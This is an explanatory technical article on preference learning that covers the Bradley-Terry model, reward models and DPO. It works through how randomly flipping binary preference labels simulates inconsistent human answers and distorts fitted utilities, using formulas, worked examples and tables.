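# Simulating inconsistent human answers by adding noise to binary preference data

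## Preferences, utilities and inconsistent answers

Preference learning means estimating what people value from the choices they make. The data are usually comparisons, each recording which of two options a person chose in answer to a question. A statistical model uses many comparisons to estimate a utility for each option, a number expressing how much the person values it. Psychologists used this approach in the 1920s to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. Chess ratings use a closely related method, and AI developers train language models on comparisons between pairs of responses.

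People answer comparisons inconsistently because they misread, get tired, change their minds, or have no firm view. To find out how much this matters, researchers add noise to preference data. They reverse some recorded choices, or write a program that answers with a known kind of error, and then check how much the estimated utilities change.

### From choices to utilities

Suppose a reader compares three summaries, A, B and C, of the same news article, two at a time. She sees each pair 15 times over several weeks.

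| Comparison | Her choices | Share for the first option | Fitted utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 10 to 5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B or C | 10 to 5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| A or C | 12 to 3 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

The last column comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In this model the chance of choosing A over B is the logistic function, written σ, of the utility gap between them:

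P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 0.69 means odds of two to one, and a gap of 1.39 means odds of four to one.

Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. For every comparison one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and adds these up:

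log-likelihood = Σ log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected))

If all three summaries had the same utility, each of the reader's 45 choices would have probability one half and the sum would be −31.2. The sum reaches its maximum, −26.6, at utilities of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. At these utilities, the expected number of wins under the model equals the observed number for each summary, which is 22 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C.

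Setting C's utility to zero is only a convention. Utilities of 101.39, 100.69 and 100 would fit exactly as well, because the formula uses only differences between utilities. Comparisons therefore identify only these gaps, not absolute levels. The size of a gap is measured relative to the randomness of the answers. If the reader valued the summaries just as before but answered more carefully, and chose A over C 14 times out of 15, the fitted gap would grow from 1.39 to 2.64. Simpson and Gurevych (2019) use this equivalence between less noise and larger gaps in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, where they represent noisier answers by shrinking the utility function and cleaner answers by stretching it.

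So the model already allows for some random answering. Thirteen of the reader's 45 choices go against the order A, B, C, and the fit accommodates them without treating any as a mistake. It needs some of them to give finite utilities. If she had always chosen A over B, B over C and A over C, her answers would have shown the order of the options but not how far apart they are, because the log-likelihood would have kept rising as the gaps widened. Hamilton and colleagues' condition for finite estimates is that, however the options are split into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one from the other group at least once.

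### Where the randomness comes from

The psychological idea behind such models, known as random utility, is older than their use in AI. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the observation that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He concluded that the perceived value of a thing fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever option seems better at that moment. The observer therefore often reverses a choice between options that are close in value, but rarely between options that are far apart.

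The exact formula depends on the distribution of the fluctuations. Normally distributed fluctuations lead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Gumbel-distributed fluctuations, which arise when a sensation reflects the strongest of many small stimuli, lead to the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, the two models usually give very similar fits. Unlike these models, Thurstone's full law allowed an ambiguous specimen to fluctuate more than a clear one, and a tolerant mood to raise both specimens in a pair together. Because Bradley-Terry lacks these terms, every pair with the same utility gap has the same chance of a surprising answer.

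Researchers disagree about whether the fluctuation reflects a person's values or is a defect in the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. In the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a utility gap of 1.10. However, the paper argues that random utility models do not distinguish this annotator from one who has no preference at all, or from one whose answers shift with the wording or the order of presentation. Likewise, an even split gives a gap of zero whether the person values both options equally or has no opinion about either.

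### Reward models and DPO

A table with one utility per option works when people compare the same few options repeatedly. But comparisons for training language models mostly involve new responses to many different prompts, and a table has no entry for a response nobody has compared yet. Developers therefore replace the table with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a utility, which the AI literature calls a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual reward model as a language model with one extra layer that produces a single number.

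The quantity to maximise stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. But the utilities no longer change independently, because all responses share the network's weights. One recorded choice can therefore shift the rewards of many similar responses. This allows the network to score text it has never seen, but it also means that a wrong answer can affect responses outside its own pair.

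Identification is also weaker, because shifting the rewards by any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged. We therefore can't determine from comparisons within prompts whether a response to one prompt has a higher reward than a response to another. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its downstream effects, not by its raw scores.

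Real choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when they don't, the training objective selects the Bradley-Terry model closest to the actual choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), averaged over pairs with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. Two datasets from the same people can therefore yield different utilities just because they contain different pairs.

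Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages: developers fit a reward model, then train the language model to produce high-reward responses while penalising it for drifting from a reference version. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best language model for any given reward has a known formula, and that one can solve that formula for the reward:

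reward(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model assigns to response y given prompt x, π_ref is the same probability for the reference version, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The prompt term cancels in the utility gap, leaving a Bradley-Terry log-likelihood in which the language model's own probabilities serve as utilities. Ordinary gradient training can maximise this likelihood. Each training step gives most weight to comparisons where the model's order disagrees with the label, including mislabelled comparisons that the model orders correctly.

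### Three signs of inconsistency

The most direct sign of inconsistency is a different answer to a repeated question. Detecting it doesn't require a view about which option is better. The Bradley-Terry model predicts some changes. Under this model, the reader above would give the same answer twice with probability 0.68 for A and C (0.8² + 0.2²) and 0.56 for A and B. Real annotators also change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and repeated their choice in 68% of 75 comparisons.

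A cycle is a set of choices that no ranking can reproduce, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It can appear even if nobody answers the same question twice. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a consistency test in 1940 that counts these "circular triads", and *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* adapts it to another method of ranking by pairs. A single cycle is weak evidence of confused values, though. If the reader answered each of her three comparisons once, she would produce a cycle in one direction with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, and in the other with probability 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/3. Both equal 4/45, so she would produce a cycle about 18% of the time even if her utilities never changed. The two probabilities are equal for any Bradley-Terry utilities, so a surplus of cycles in one direction would be evidence against the model.

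Cycles can also come from pooling answers from people who are each perfectly consistent. Suppose one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this pattern, known as Condorcet's paradox, to show that no reward model can represent such a group preference. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the nine answers gives all three options the same utility, since each wins three times and loses three, so the estimate loses the three people's strong views. Something similar can happen within one respondent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in language models' choices to a mixture of competing orderings, each coherent.

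Disagreement with a reference answer is the easiest sign of inconsistency to count but the hardest to interpret. The reference may be an expert's judgement or the majority vote. In a noise experiment, it is the clean label, the choice before the researcher added noise, and that label may be wrong. Simpson and Gurevych criticise earlier methods for crowdsourced data for treating all disagreement as labelling error, even though people differ in taste. Some also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Either could answer repeated questions the same way every time, never produce a cycle, and still often disagree with the reference.

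### Why researchers simulate inconsistency

Nobody knows the true utilities of real people, so nobody can measure the error of an estimate. A researcher can test whether fitted utilities predict choices held back from the fit, but those choices come from the same inconsistent people. A model could also predict choices well and still be wrong about what a person values, as with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016). The paper also includes a simulated case in which an agent visits a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Without that allowance, the model inferred a preference for donuts and had to attribute one of the three trips to noise.

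In a simulation, the researcher knows the true utilities because they set them. They can fix the utilities of A, B and C at 1.39, 0.69 and 0, generate answers with a chosen kind of error, fit the model, and subtract the true gaps between utilities from the fitted ones. If they start from a dataset of human choices instead, the true utilities remain unknown. The researcher then reverses some of the choices and compares the new fit with the fit to the original choices. This measures the effect of the added errors on top of whatever errors the people had already made.

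*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) is an early example of both known answers and an explicit allowance for error. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. These tasks had a true reward, hidden from the learning system, so the researchers could score the result and replace the human with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better because the instructions asked people to favour robots that stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as the same number of answers from the program or slightly worse, and often matched the results of 40% fewer program answers. Christiano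 and colleagues suggested human error, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling rates as possible reasons. Researchers can separate these reasons by having the program make one chosen kind of error instead of none.

Their reward predictor contained a noise assumption of its own. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that mistakes all but disappear when the utility gap is large: at a gap of 6, about one answer in 400 goes to the worse option. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people have some constant chance of slipping up however obvious the question. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random:

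P(A over B) = 0.9 σ(u(A) − u(B)) + 0.05

Assuming that 10% of answers are random keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a single careless answer to an easy question can no longer pull the fitted utilities far. The 10% figure was assumed, not measured, and none of the paper's ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) tested the effect of removing this assumption. A random answer matches the person's real choice half the time, so answering at random in 10% of comparisons has the same effect on the choice probabilities as reversing 5% of the choices.

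## Flipping recorded choices at a fixed rate

The simplest way to add errors to preference data is to reverse some of the recorded choices at random. With uniform flips, every comparison has the same probability ε of being reversed, regardless of how easy the question was or who answered it. Real people probably don't make errors this evenly, but the method has the advantage that the researcher knows how many choices were reversed and which ones.

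### The procedure

1. Choose a flip rate ε. Papers from 2026 use rates from 5% to 50%.
2. Set aside the comparisons that must stay clean, above all the test set.
3. For each remaining comparison, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and mark the comparison if the number is below ε.
4. In each marked comparison, swap the chosen and the rejected option. Change nothing else.
5. Save the list of marked comparisons, together with ε and the random seed (the starting number that lets anyone repeat the same draws).
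6. Train on the altered set and score the result on clean labels.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) applies this procedure to a dataset of Reddit posts with two summaries each and a dataset of conversations with two candidate replies from an AI assistant. It uses flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and alters only the training data.

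Some methods need a few trustworthy comparisons during training, which the researcher has to reserve before flipping any choices. *CleanRM* (2026), for example, reserves 5% of the clean training data and corrupts the rest, although its flip probabilities vary between comparisons.

The highest flip rate in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) is 50%. At that rate, a recorded choice carries no information about the clean label, so a reward model that beat chance on clean labels consistently across seeds would point to a mistake in the experiment. Above 50%, the data reflect the opposite preferences, since flipping 90% of the choices is equivalent to reversing all of them and then flipping 10%.

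Researchers usually score a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. *Aligning to Illusions* uses the same 8,552 test comparisons at every flip rate. For language models trained with DPO, researchers more often report a win rate. Qu and colleagues use GPT-5.1 to judge responses to 800 test prompts per task. It judges each pair of responses in both orders, and they count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

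A win rate also depends on the opponent. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses two opponents in separate tests. The first is a DPO model trained on clean data, so a falling win rate means that the tested method is getting worse. The second is a DPO model trained on the same flipped data as the tested method. Against this second opponent, the average win rate of the paper's own method on one dataset rises from 50.0% without flips to 72.3% at a flip rate of 30%. The win rate could rise this way even if the flips made the method worse, as long as they harmed the opponent more.

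Researchers can use the saved record to check how a method treated the flipped comparisons. Qu and colleagues compare the weights their method gave to flipped and unflipped comparisons. They also give the true flip rate to two of the competing methods, which need it as an input. Nobody would know this rate with real data, so these two methods are tested under favourable conditions.

### Independent draws and exact shares

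The procedure above decides each flip independently, so the number of flips varies. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead flip a fixed number of randomly chosen comparisons. They calculate this number by multiplying the total number of comparisons by the flip rate and rounding down.

| Source | How it draws the flips | Flip rates | What it scores |
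|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Independently | 20%, 30%, 40% | Win rate |
| Cho and colleagues | Independently | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | Win rate |
| Duan and colleagues | Exact share | 10% to 40% | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
| *Aligning to Illusions* | Exact share | 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |

The choice hardly matters for large datasets. *Aligning to Illusions* uses 160,800 training comparisons. Independent draws at 20% would flip 32,160 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 160, so the actual rate would almost always be within 0.3 percentage points of 20%.

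The choice between independent draws and flipping an exact share matters a lot when there are few comparisons. The reader from the previous section made 45 choices between three summaries. At ε = 0.1, independent draws flip 4.5 of her choices on average, but about 8% of the time they flip fewer than two or more than eight. The actual flip rate can easily be 4% in one run and 18% in the next. Flipping an exact share always gives four flips, but they are not quite independent, because each one makes the others slightly less likely. The formulas for consistency below assume independent draws.

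### Why methods share the same flips

Two sets of flips at the same rate can harm training by different amounts. One may flip many comparisons that the model could have learned from, while the other mostly flips near-duplicates. If each method had its own set, part of the difference between their scores would be due to chance. Qu and colleagues therefore use the same set of flips for every method at a given flip rate and seed. Cho and colleagues likewise share the random seed across methods, so that all of them train on the same corrupted data.

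Giving both methods the same flips makes the comparison fairer, but the researcher has to repeat the whole experiment with new draws to learn whether the result holds for other flips. Training is also random. Cho and colleagues trained DPO with three seeds on data without added flips, and its win rate against a fixed opponent on a test of 80 prompts had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. A lead of a few points in a single run on such a small test is therefore weak evidence, even if both methods were trained on identical flips. *Aligning to Illusions* trains one of its two reward models with five seeds at each flip rate and the other with three.

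The researcher can also keep the random numbers from step 3 and raise only ε, so that every comparison flipped at 10% is also flipped at 20%. Because the sets are nested, a change in the score between the two rates comes from the additional flips instead of a new selection. Cho and colleagues nest their sets in a related experiment, where they replace up to 30% of the comparisons with pairs of equally rated responses and choose the "winner" at random. Those labels are arbitrary but not flipped, because neither choice would have been right.

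### Random labels are not flips

"We randomised 20% of the labels" can mean two different things. If the researcher reversed 20% of the choices, the flip rate is 20%. If they replaced 20% of the choices with coin tosses, the flip rate is only 10%, for the same reason as with the random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed. In general, replacing a share r of the labels with coin tosses gives

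ε = r/2

A method that withstands 40% random labels has therefore withstood a flip rate of 20%. The two procedures differ most when applied to every label, because replacing them all with coin tosses destroys all information about the preferences, while flipping them only reverses it.

The ambiguity also affects a toy experiment in which a neural network learned the right order of a list from comparisons, even when about 10% of the choices were random. If "random" meant a coin toss, only about 5% of the choices were wrong.

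### Errors that were already in the data

Most experiments start from real datasets, whose labels already contain errors. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so the total error rate rises by less than the flip rate.

Suppose that 25 of 100 labels are wrong and the researcher flips 20 at random. On average, 5 of the 20 flips hit wrong labels and correct them, while the other 15 hit correct labels and spoil them. This leaves 25 − 5 + 15 = 35 wrong labels, not 45. With ε₀ for the existing error rate, the general formula is

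total error rate = ε₀(1 − ε) + (1 − ε₀)ε = ε₀ + ε − 2ε₀ε

The first term counts existing errors that are not flipped, and the second counts correct labels that are flipped. The formula holds even if the existing errors cluster in hard comparisons, because every label is equally likely to be flipped. It fails if the added noise is also concentrated in hard comparisons.

In this example, the record of swaps includes only 15 of the 35 wrong labels. The other 20 are original errors in comparisons that the researcher didn't flip. The record also includes 5 flips that corrected wrong labels. If a detector found exactly the 35 wrong labels, checking it against the record would therefore show 20 false alarms and 5 missed flips. Cho and colleagues warn against treating their own flip markers as ground truth, because the unmarked comparisons may contain natural annotation errors and ambiguous pairs.

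It is hard to determine ε₀ for a given dataset. Cho and colleagues compared 8,000 labels from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with the output of a separate reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of them. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, so 22.9% isn't the labels' error rate. If it were, a flip rate of 20% would raise the total error rate to 34%. Qu and colleagues used three language models to check the original labels in a small reference set, and reversed those that all three marked as wrong.

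In simulated control tasks, researchers can compare human choices with the reward built into the simulator. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) finds that human choices contradict this reward in 60% of comparisons in one robot-hand dataset and 55% in another. By the formula, flipping 20% of the labels at random would lower the 60% to 56%, because more than half of the flips would be corrections. The paper tests added noise on other tasks, with simulated four-legged robots. The 60% may overstate human error, since people may have judged the movements by something other than the simulator's reward.

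The same formula applies when the researcher generates the original choices from known utilities. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) analyses a model in which each clean choice is drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model and some choices are then reversed. A clean label can therefore favour the option with the lower utility. For summaries A and B, whose utilities differ by 0.69, this happens a third of the time. After flips at ε = 0.1, 37% of the choices favour the lower-utility option, although only 10% are recorded as flipped. Researchers therefore need to say whether a "correct" answer is one that matches the clean label or the utilities.

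### Flipping the test labels too

If the researcher flips the whole dataset before splitting it, the test set contains flips as well. The measured accuracy then falls even for a model that the flips didn't harm. A model with accuracy a on clean labels agrees with a flipped test label if it was right and the label stayed the same, or if it was wrong and the label changed:

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

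When test labels are flipped at a rate of ε = 0.2, a model with 80% accuracy on clean labels scores 68%, and a perfect model scores 80%. Someone who compared the 68% with an earlier 80% on clean test labels would blame the training data for a drop caused entirely by the flipped test labels.

Flipping labels also shrinks the measured differences between models. A second model with 75% accuracy on clean labels would score 65%, so a five-point lead shrinks to three. Uniform flips don't change which model is expected to score higher, but detecting the smaller lead takes nearly three times as many test comparisons (1/0.6² ≈ 2.8).

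Developers often use validation labels to decide which saved version of a model to keep. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models for graded answers, selects the version with the highest validation accuracy. In a noise experiment, clean validation labels make this choice more reliable than it would be in practice, where the validation data would have the same kinds of errors as the training data. A realistic design would flip labels in the validation set used for selection but keep a separate, clean test set for the final score.

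### What uniform flips do to consistency

Flips also create changed answers and cycles, two of the signs of inconsistency described earlier. The effect is easiest to calculate if the original answers follow a strict order, so that without flips the person would always repeat her answers and never produce a cycle.

Suppose she answers the same question twice, and each answer has its own independent chance ε of a flip. The recorded answers agree if neither flips, with probability (1 − ε)², or if both do, with probability ε²:

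P(agreement) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%.

For cycles, take three options in the order A, B, C. The original answers are A over B, B over C and A over C. Two patterns of flips turn them into a cycle:

- Only the answer about A and C flips, which gives A over B, B over C and C over A. The probability is ε(1 − ε)².
- The other two answers flip and this one doesn't, which gives B over A, C over B and A over C. The probability is ε²(1 − ε).

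Their sum simplifies because (1 − ε) + ε = 1:

P(cycle) = ε(1 − ε)² + ε²(1 − ε) = ε(1 − ε)

| Flip rate | Two answers agree | Three answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 82% | 9% |
| 20% | 68% | 16% |
| 30% | 58% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

The last row shows what pure guessing would produce. The disagreement rate is always twice the cycle rate if the answers come from a strict order plus uniform flips, so comparing the two rates is a simple way to check whether a set of answers could have come from that model. For example, the ten participants who repeated 68% of their choices after three days would fit a flip rate of 20%, and we would expect cycles in 16% of their triples.

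Cycles reveal only some of the flips. At ε = 0.1, 27% of triples contain at least one flip, but only 9% form a cycle. If the original order is A, B, C and only the answer about A and B flips, the answers still give a consistent order, B, A, C. A person's answers can therefore contain many errors and few cycles. But a few flips can also produce many cycles when every option is compared with every other. Ten options need 45 comparisons and form 120 triples, so at ε = 0.1 the expected totals are 4.5 flips and 10.8 cycles.

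At ε = 0.1, the first direction of the cycle has a probability of 8.1% and the second 0.9%, because the first requires one flip and the second requires two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions are always equally likely. No Bradley-Terry model can therefore exactly describe data produced by uniform flips on a strict order, even though researchers usually fit that model to such data.

Uniform flips also scatter cycles over the whole set of options, so a researcher who wants to study a cycle in one place has to add it deliberately. The toy experiment with the sorted list also did this by making the choices among some neighbouring items circular. The network still recovered roughly the right utilities, but it pushed the utilities of items near the cycle closer together.

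If the original answers already vary, agreement is below 100% before any flips, and flips lower it further. The reader chose A over C 80% of the time and would give the same answer twice with probability 68%. Flipping choices at ε = 0.1 lowers the recorded share for A to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the probability that two recorded answers match to 62%.

### Why one fixed flip can't imitate a second answer

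The agreement formula applies to two recorded answers to the same question, each with its own random draw. The flipping procedure makes only one draw per comparison and saves the result, so repeated lookups of a flipped comparison return the same wrong answer. Measured this way, agreement is 100% at every flip rate. The altered dataset resembles a person who holds a firm but wrong opinion on 10% of the questions more than one who changes her mind.

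The difference matters for any method that repeats questions to reduce noise. Suppose it asks each question three times and takes the majority answer. With a fresh draw at ε = 0.1 each time, the majority is wrong only if two or three of the answers flip:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 2.8%

If the flip is drawn once and saved, all three answers are the same, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time. An experiment with saved flips would therefore suggest that asking again is useless, even if the human errors it simulates would average out over repeated answers.

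Drawing new flips each time training passes over the data doesn't solve this either. Over many passes, the model would train on each comparison with the clean label about 90% of the time and the reversed label about 10%, as if hundreds of people had answered every question. To imitate one person answering the same question twice, the researcher should store two answers with independent draws and leave both unchanged during training.

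## How uniform flips change the fitted utilities

Reversing choices at random pulls the recorded share for each option towards one half, so preferences look weaker than they are. This affects large utility gaps more than small ones. In the examples below, the clean choices come from the Bradley-Terry model with known utilities. The datasets are large enough for chance variation to average out, except in examples about the number of comparisons.

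### The distortion of a single gap

Let Δ be the true utility gap between A and B, so that the clean choice is A with probability σ(Δ). A recorded choice of A is either an unflipped A or a flipped B, so

P(recorded choice is A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

A researcher who ignores the flips fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For a single pair, the fitted gap is then the logarithm of the recorded odds:

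fitted gap = ln [(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)) / (1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ))]

At ε = 0.2 and a true utility gap of 1, A is chosen 73.1% of the time before flips. After flips, A's share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.731 = 63.9%, which gives odds of 1.77 to 1 and a fitted gap of 0.57. With a true gap of 3, flips lower A's share from 95.3% to 77.2%, and the fitted gap is 1.22.

| True gap | Fitted gap at ε = 0.1 | Fitted gap at ε = 0.2 | Fitted gap at ε = 0.4 |
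|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The recorded share for A can never exceed 1 − ε, however much better A is, so the fitted gap stays below ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is ln 4 at ε = 0.2.

Flips multiply small gaps by about 1 − 2ε. Near zero, σ(Δ) is about 1/2 + Δ/4, so the recorded share is about 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)Δ/4, the same as for an unflipped pair with a gap of (1 − 2ε)Δ. Larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. At ε = 0.2, the factor for small gaps is 0.6. A gap of 0.5 keeps 59% of its size, a gap of 3 keeps 41%, and a gap of 5 keeps 27%.

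Uniform flips therefore don't multiply every gap by the same factor, unlike the noise that Simpson and Gurevych represent by shrinking the utility function. At ε = 0.2, a gap of 3 becomes 1.22 and a gap of 1 becomes 0.57, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to 2.1.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the same formula to DPO and points out that flips change the log-odds, which biases the fit. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, because the fitted gap converges to the wrong value. A researcher who knows ε can invert the formula or use a loss function that corrects for the flips.

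The formula also covers some flips that look uneven. Suppose an annotator never errs when the better response comes first but picks the wrong one 20% of the time when the better response comes second. If the order is random, every pair has an average flip rate of 10%, and the fit is the same as with uniform flips at that rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this equivalence for reward models in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025).

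### Gaps that no longer add up

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the first and third of three options is the sum of the two gaps in between. Take options D, E and F with utilities of 3, 1.5 and 0. At ε = 0.2, the recorded choices between D and E imply a gap of 0.80, and so do those between E and F. The sum is 1.61 before rounding, but the recorded choices between D and F imply a gap of 1.22. No three utilities match all of these choices, so the result of the fit depends on which pairs the dataset contains:

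| Pairs in the dataset | Fitted gap D to E | Fitted gap E to F | Fitted gap D to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| D–E and E–F | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| D–F and E–F | 0.41 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| D–E and D–F | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| All three, equally often | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.37 |

Without flips, every row would show 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted utilities converge to the true ones under very general ways of selecting pairs. The selection of pairs then affects only how precise the estimates are, whereas with flips it also affects which values they approach.

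The compromise in the last row is the closest Bradley-Terry model, as in the result by Pukdee and colleagues. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves the corresponding result for DPO, where each pair is weighted by the number of times it was compared.

Detecting the failure of additivity takes many comparisons. For D, E and F, each pair needs about 400 comparisons before the difference between 1.61 and 1.22 reaches two standard errors. The reader's three summaries have smaller gaps of 0.69 each, which add up to 1.39. At ε = 0.2, the pairs would imply gaps of 0.41 each, with a sum of 0.81, and a direct gap of 0.75. Detecting that difference would take about 16,000 comparisons per pair. Uniform flips are therefore hard to distinguish from a change of scale when all gaps are small.

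A model that violates additivity only slightly can also be worth keeping. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) studied Elo, the chess rating system, which updates Bradley-Terry utilities after each game. They simulated games between players with a clear order of strength, but with results that didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. When each player had few games, Elo predicted results better than more flexible models, because those had too many quantities to estimate. The flexible models could overtake Elo once each player had many games.

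### When the order survives

Flipping choices at any rate below 50% leaves the better option in each pair with more than half of the recorded choices. Whether the fitted utilities put the options in the right order still depends on which pairs are selected.

Uniform flips preserve the order of the fitted utilities if the dataset compares all pairs equally often. At the best fit, each option's expected wins equal its observed wins, as with the reader's three summaries. With equal numbers of comparisons, an option with a higher fitted utility has more expected wins than one with a lower fitted utility, because it has a better chance against every shared opponent and is more likely to win their direct comparison. The fitted utilities therefore have the same order as the observed wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any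 choice probabilities, including those that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. They call an option's average chance of winning its Borda count, after a voting rule.

Uniform flips turn an average win share of b into ε + (1 − 2ε)b. This increases with b as long as ε is below 0.5, so the rankings by wins and by fitted utility stay the same.

Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for players matched uniformly at random, as long as a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Bradley-Terry choices still meet this condition after uniform flips. But Tang and colleagues warn that the ranking can be wrong under arbitrary matching, even with unlimited data.

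With three options, uniform flips can't cause such a failure, however many comparisons each pair gets. Suppose D is better than E, but the fit puts E level with D or ahead. The model then predicts too few wins for D over E, so to match each option's total wins, it must predict too many for D over F and too few for E over F. But D's recorded share of wins against F is higher than E's, so the model's predicted share must also be higher for D. That would put D ahead of E in the fit, which is a contradiction.

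Four options are enough for a reversal. Add an option G with a utility of 5, and let the dataset contain only the pairs D–E, E–F and F–G. At ε = 0.2 the fit is:

| Option | True utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | 1.36 |
| D | 3 | 1.61 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| F | 0 | 0 |

The fit places D above G, although G's true utility is much higher. D's utility comes from two moderate gaps, each of which shrinks by about half, while G's comes from one large gap, whose fitted value cannot exceed 1.39. Raising G's true utility to 100 would not correct the order, and neither would more comparisons of the same three pairs. Adding about seven direct comparisons between D and G for every 100 comparisons of each of the other three pairs is enough to correct it.

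These results assume that each option has its own adjustable utility. In a reward model or a language model the utilities share weights, and the fitted order can then be wrong even without flips. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Their toy language model has one parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response relative to the third only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first, because it beats the third. This makes the second response, the best one, less likely, and the average true reward falls below its level before training. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses, DPO moves the parameter in the right direction. The example has unlimited comparisons and no flips, so a reversed order in a trained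 network isn't by itself evidence of flips.

If the fitted rewards keep the correct order, that is enough for some purposes. Nishimori and colleagues prove that when a reward ranks all responses correctly, the best language model for that reward under the usual drift penalty has a higher average true reward than the reference version. The size of the improvement depends on the reward gaps and isn't part of the theorem. Suppose the reference version gives two responses the same probability, and their true rewards differ by 3. With a penalty strength of β = 1, the best language model would choose the better response 95% of the time. After flips at ε = 0.2, the fitted gap is 1.22 and this share falls to 77%. With β = 0.1, the share would be above 99.99% in both cases, so the same shrinkage may have almost no effect when the penalty is weak.

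### Perfectly consistent answers

Some simulated respondents, such as the program that Christiano and colleagues used, always choose the option with the higher utility. The estimated utility of an option that wins every comparison diverges to infinity (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026).

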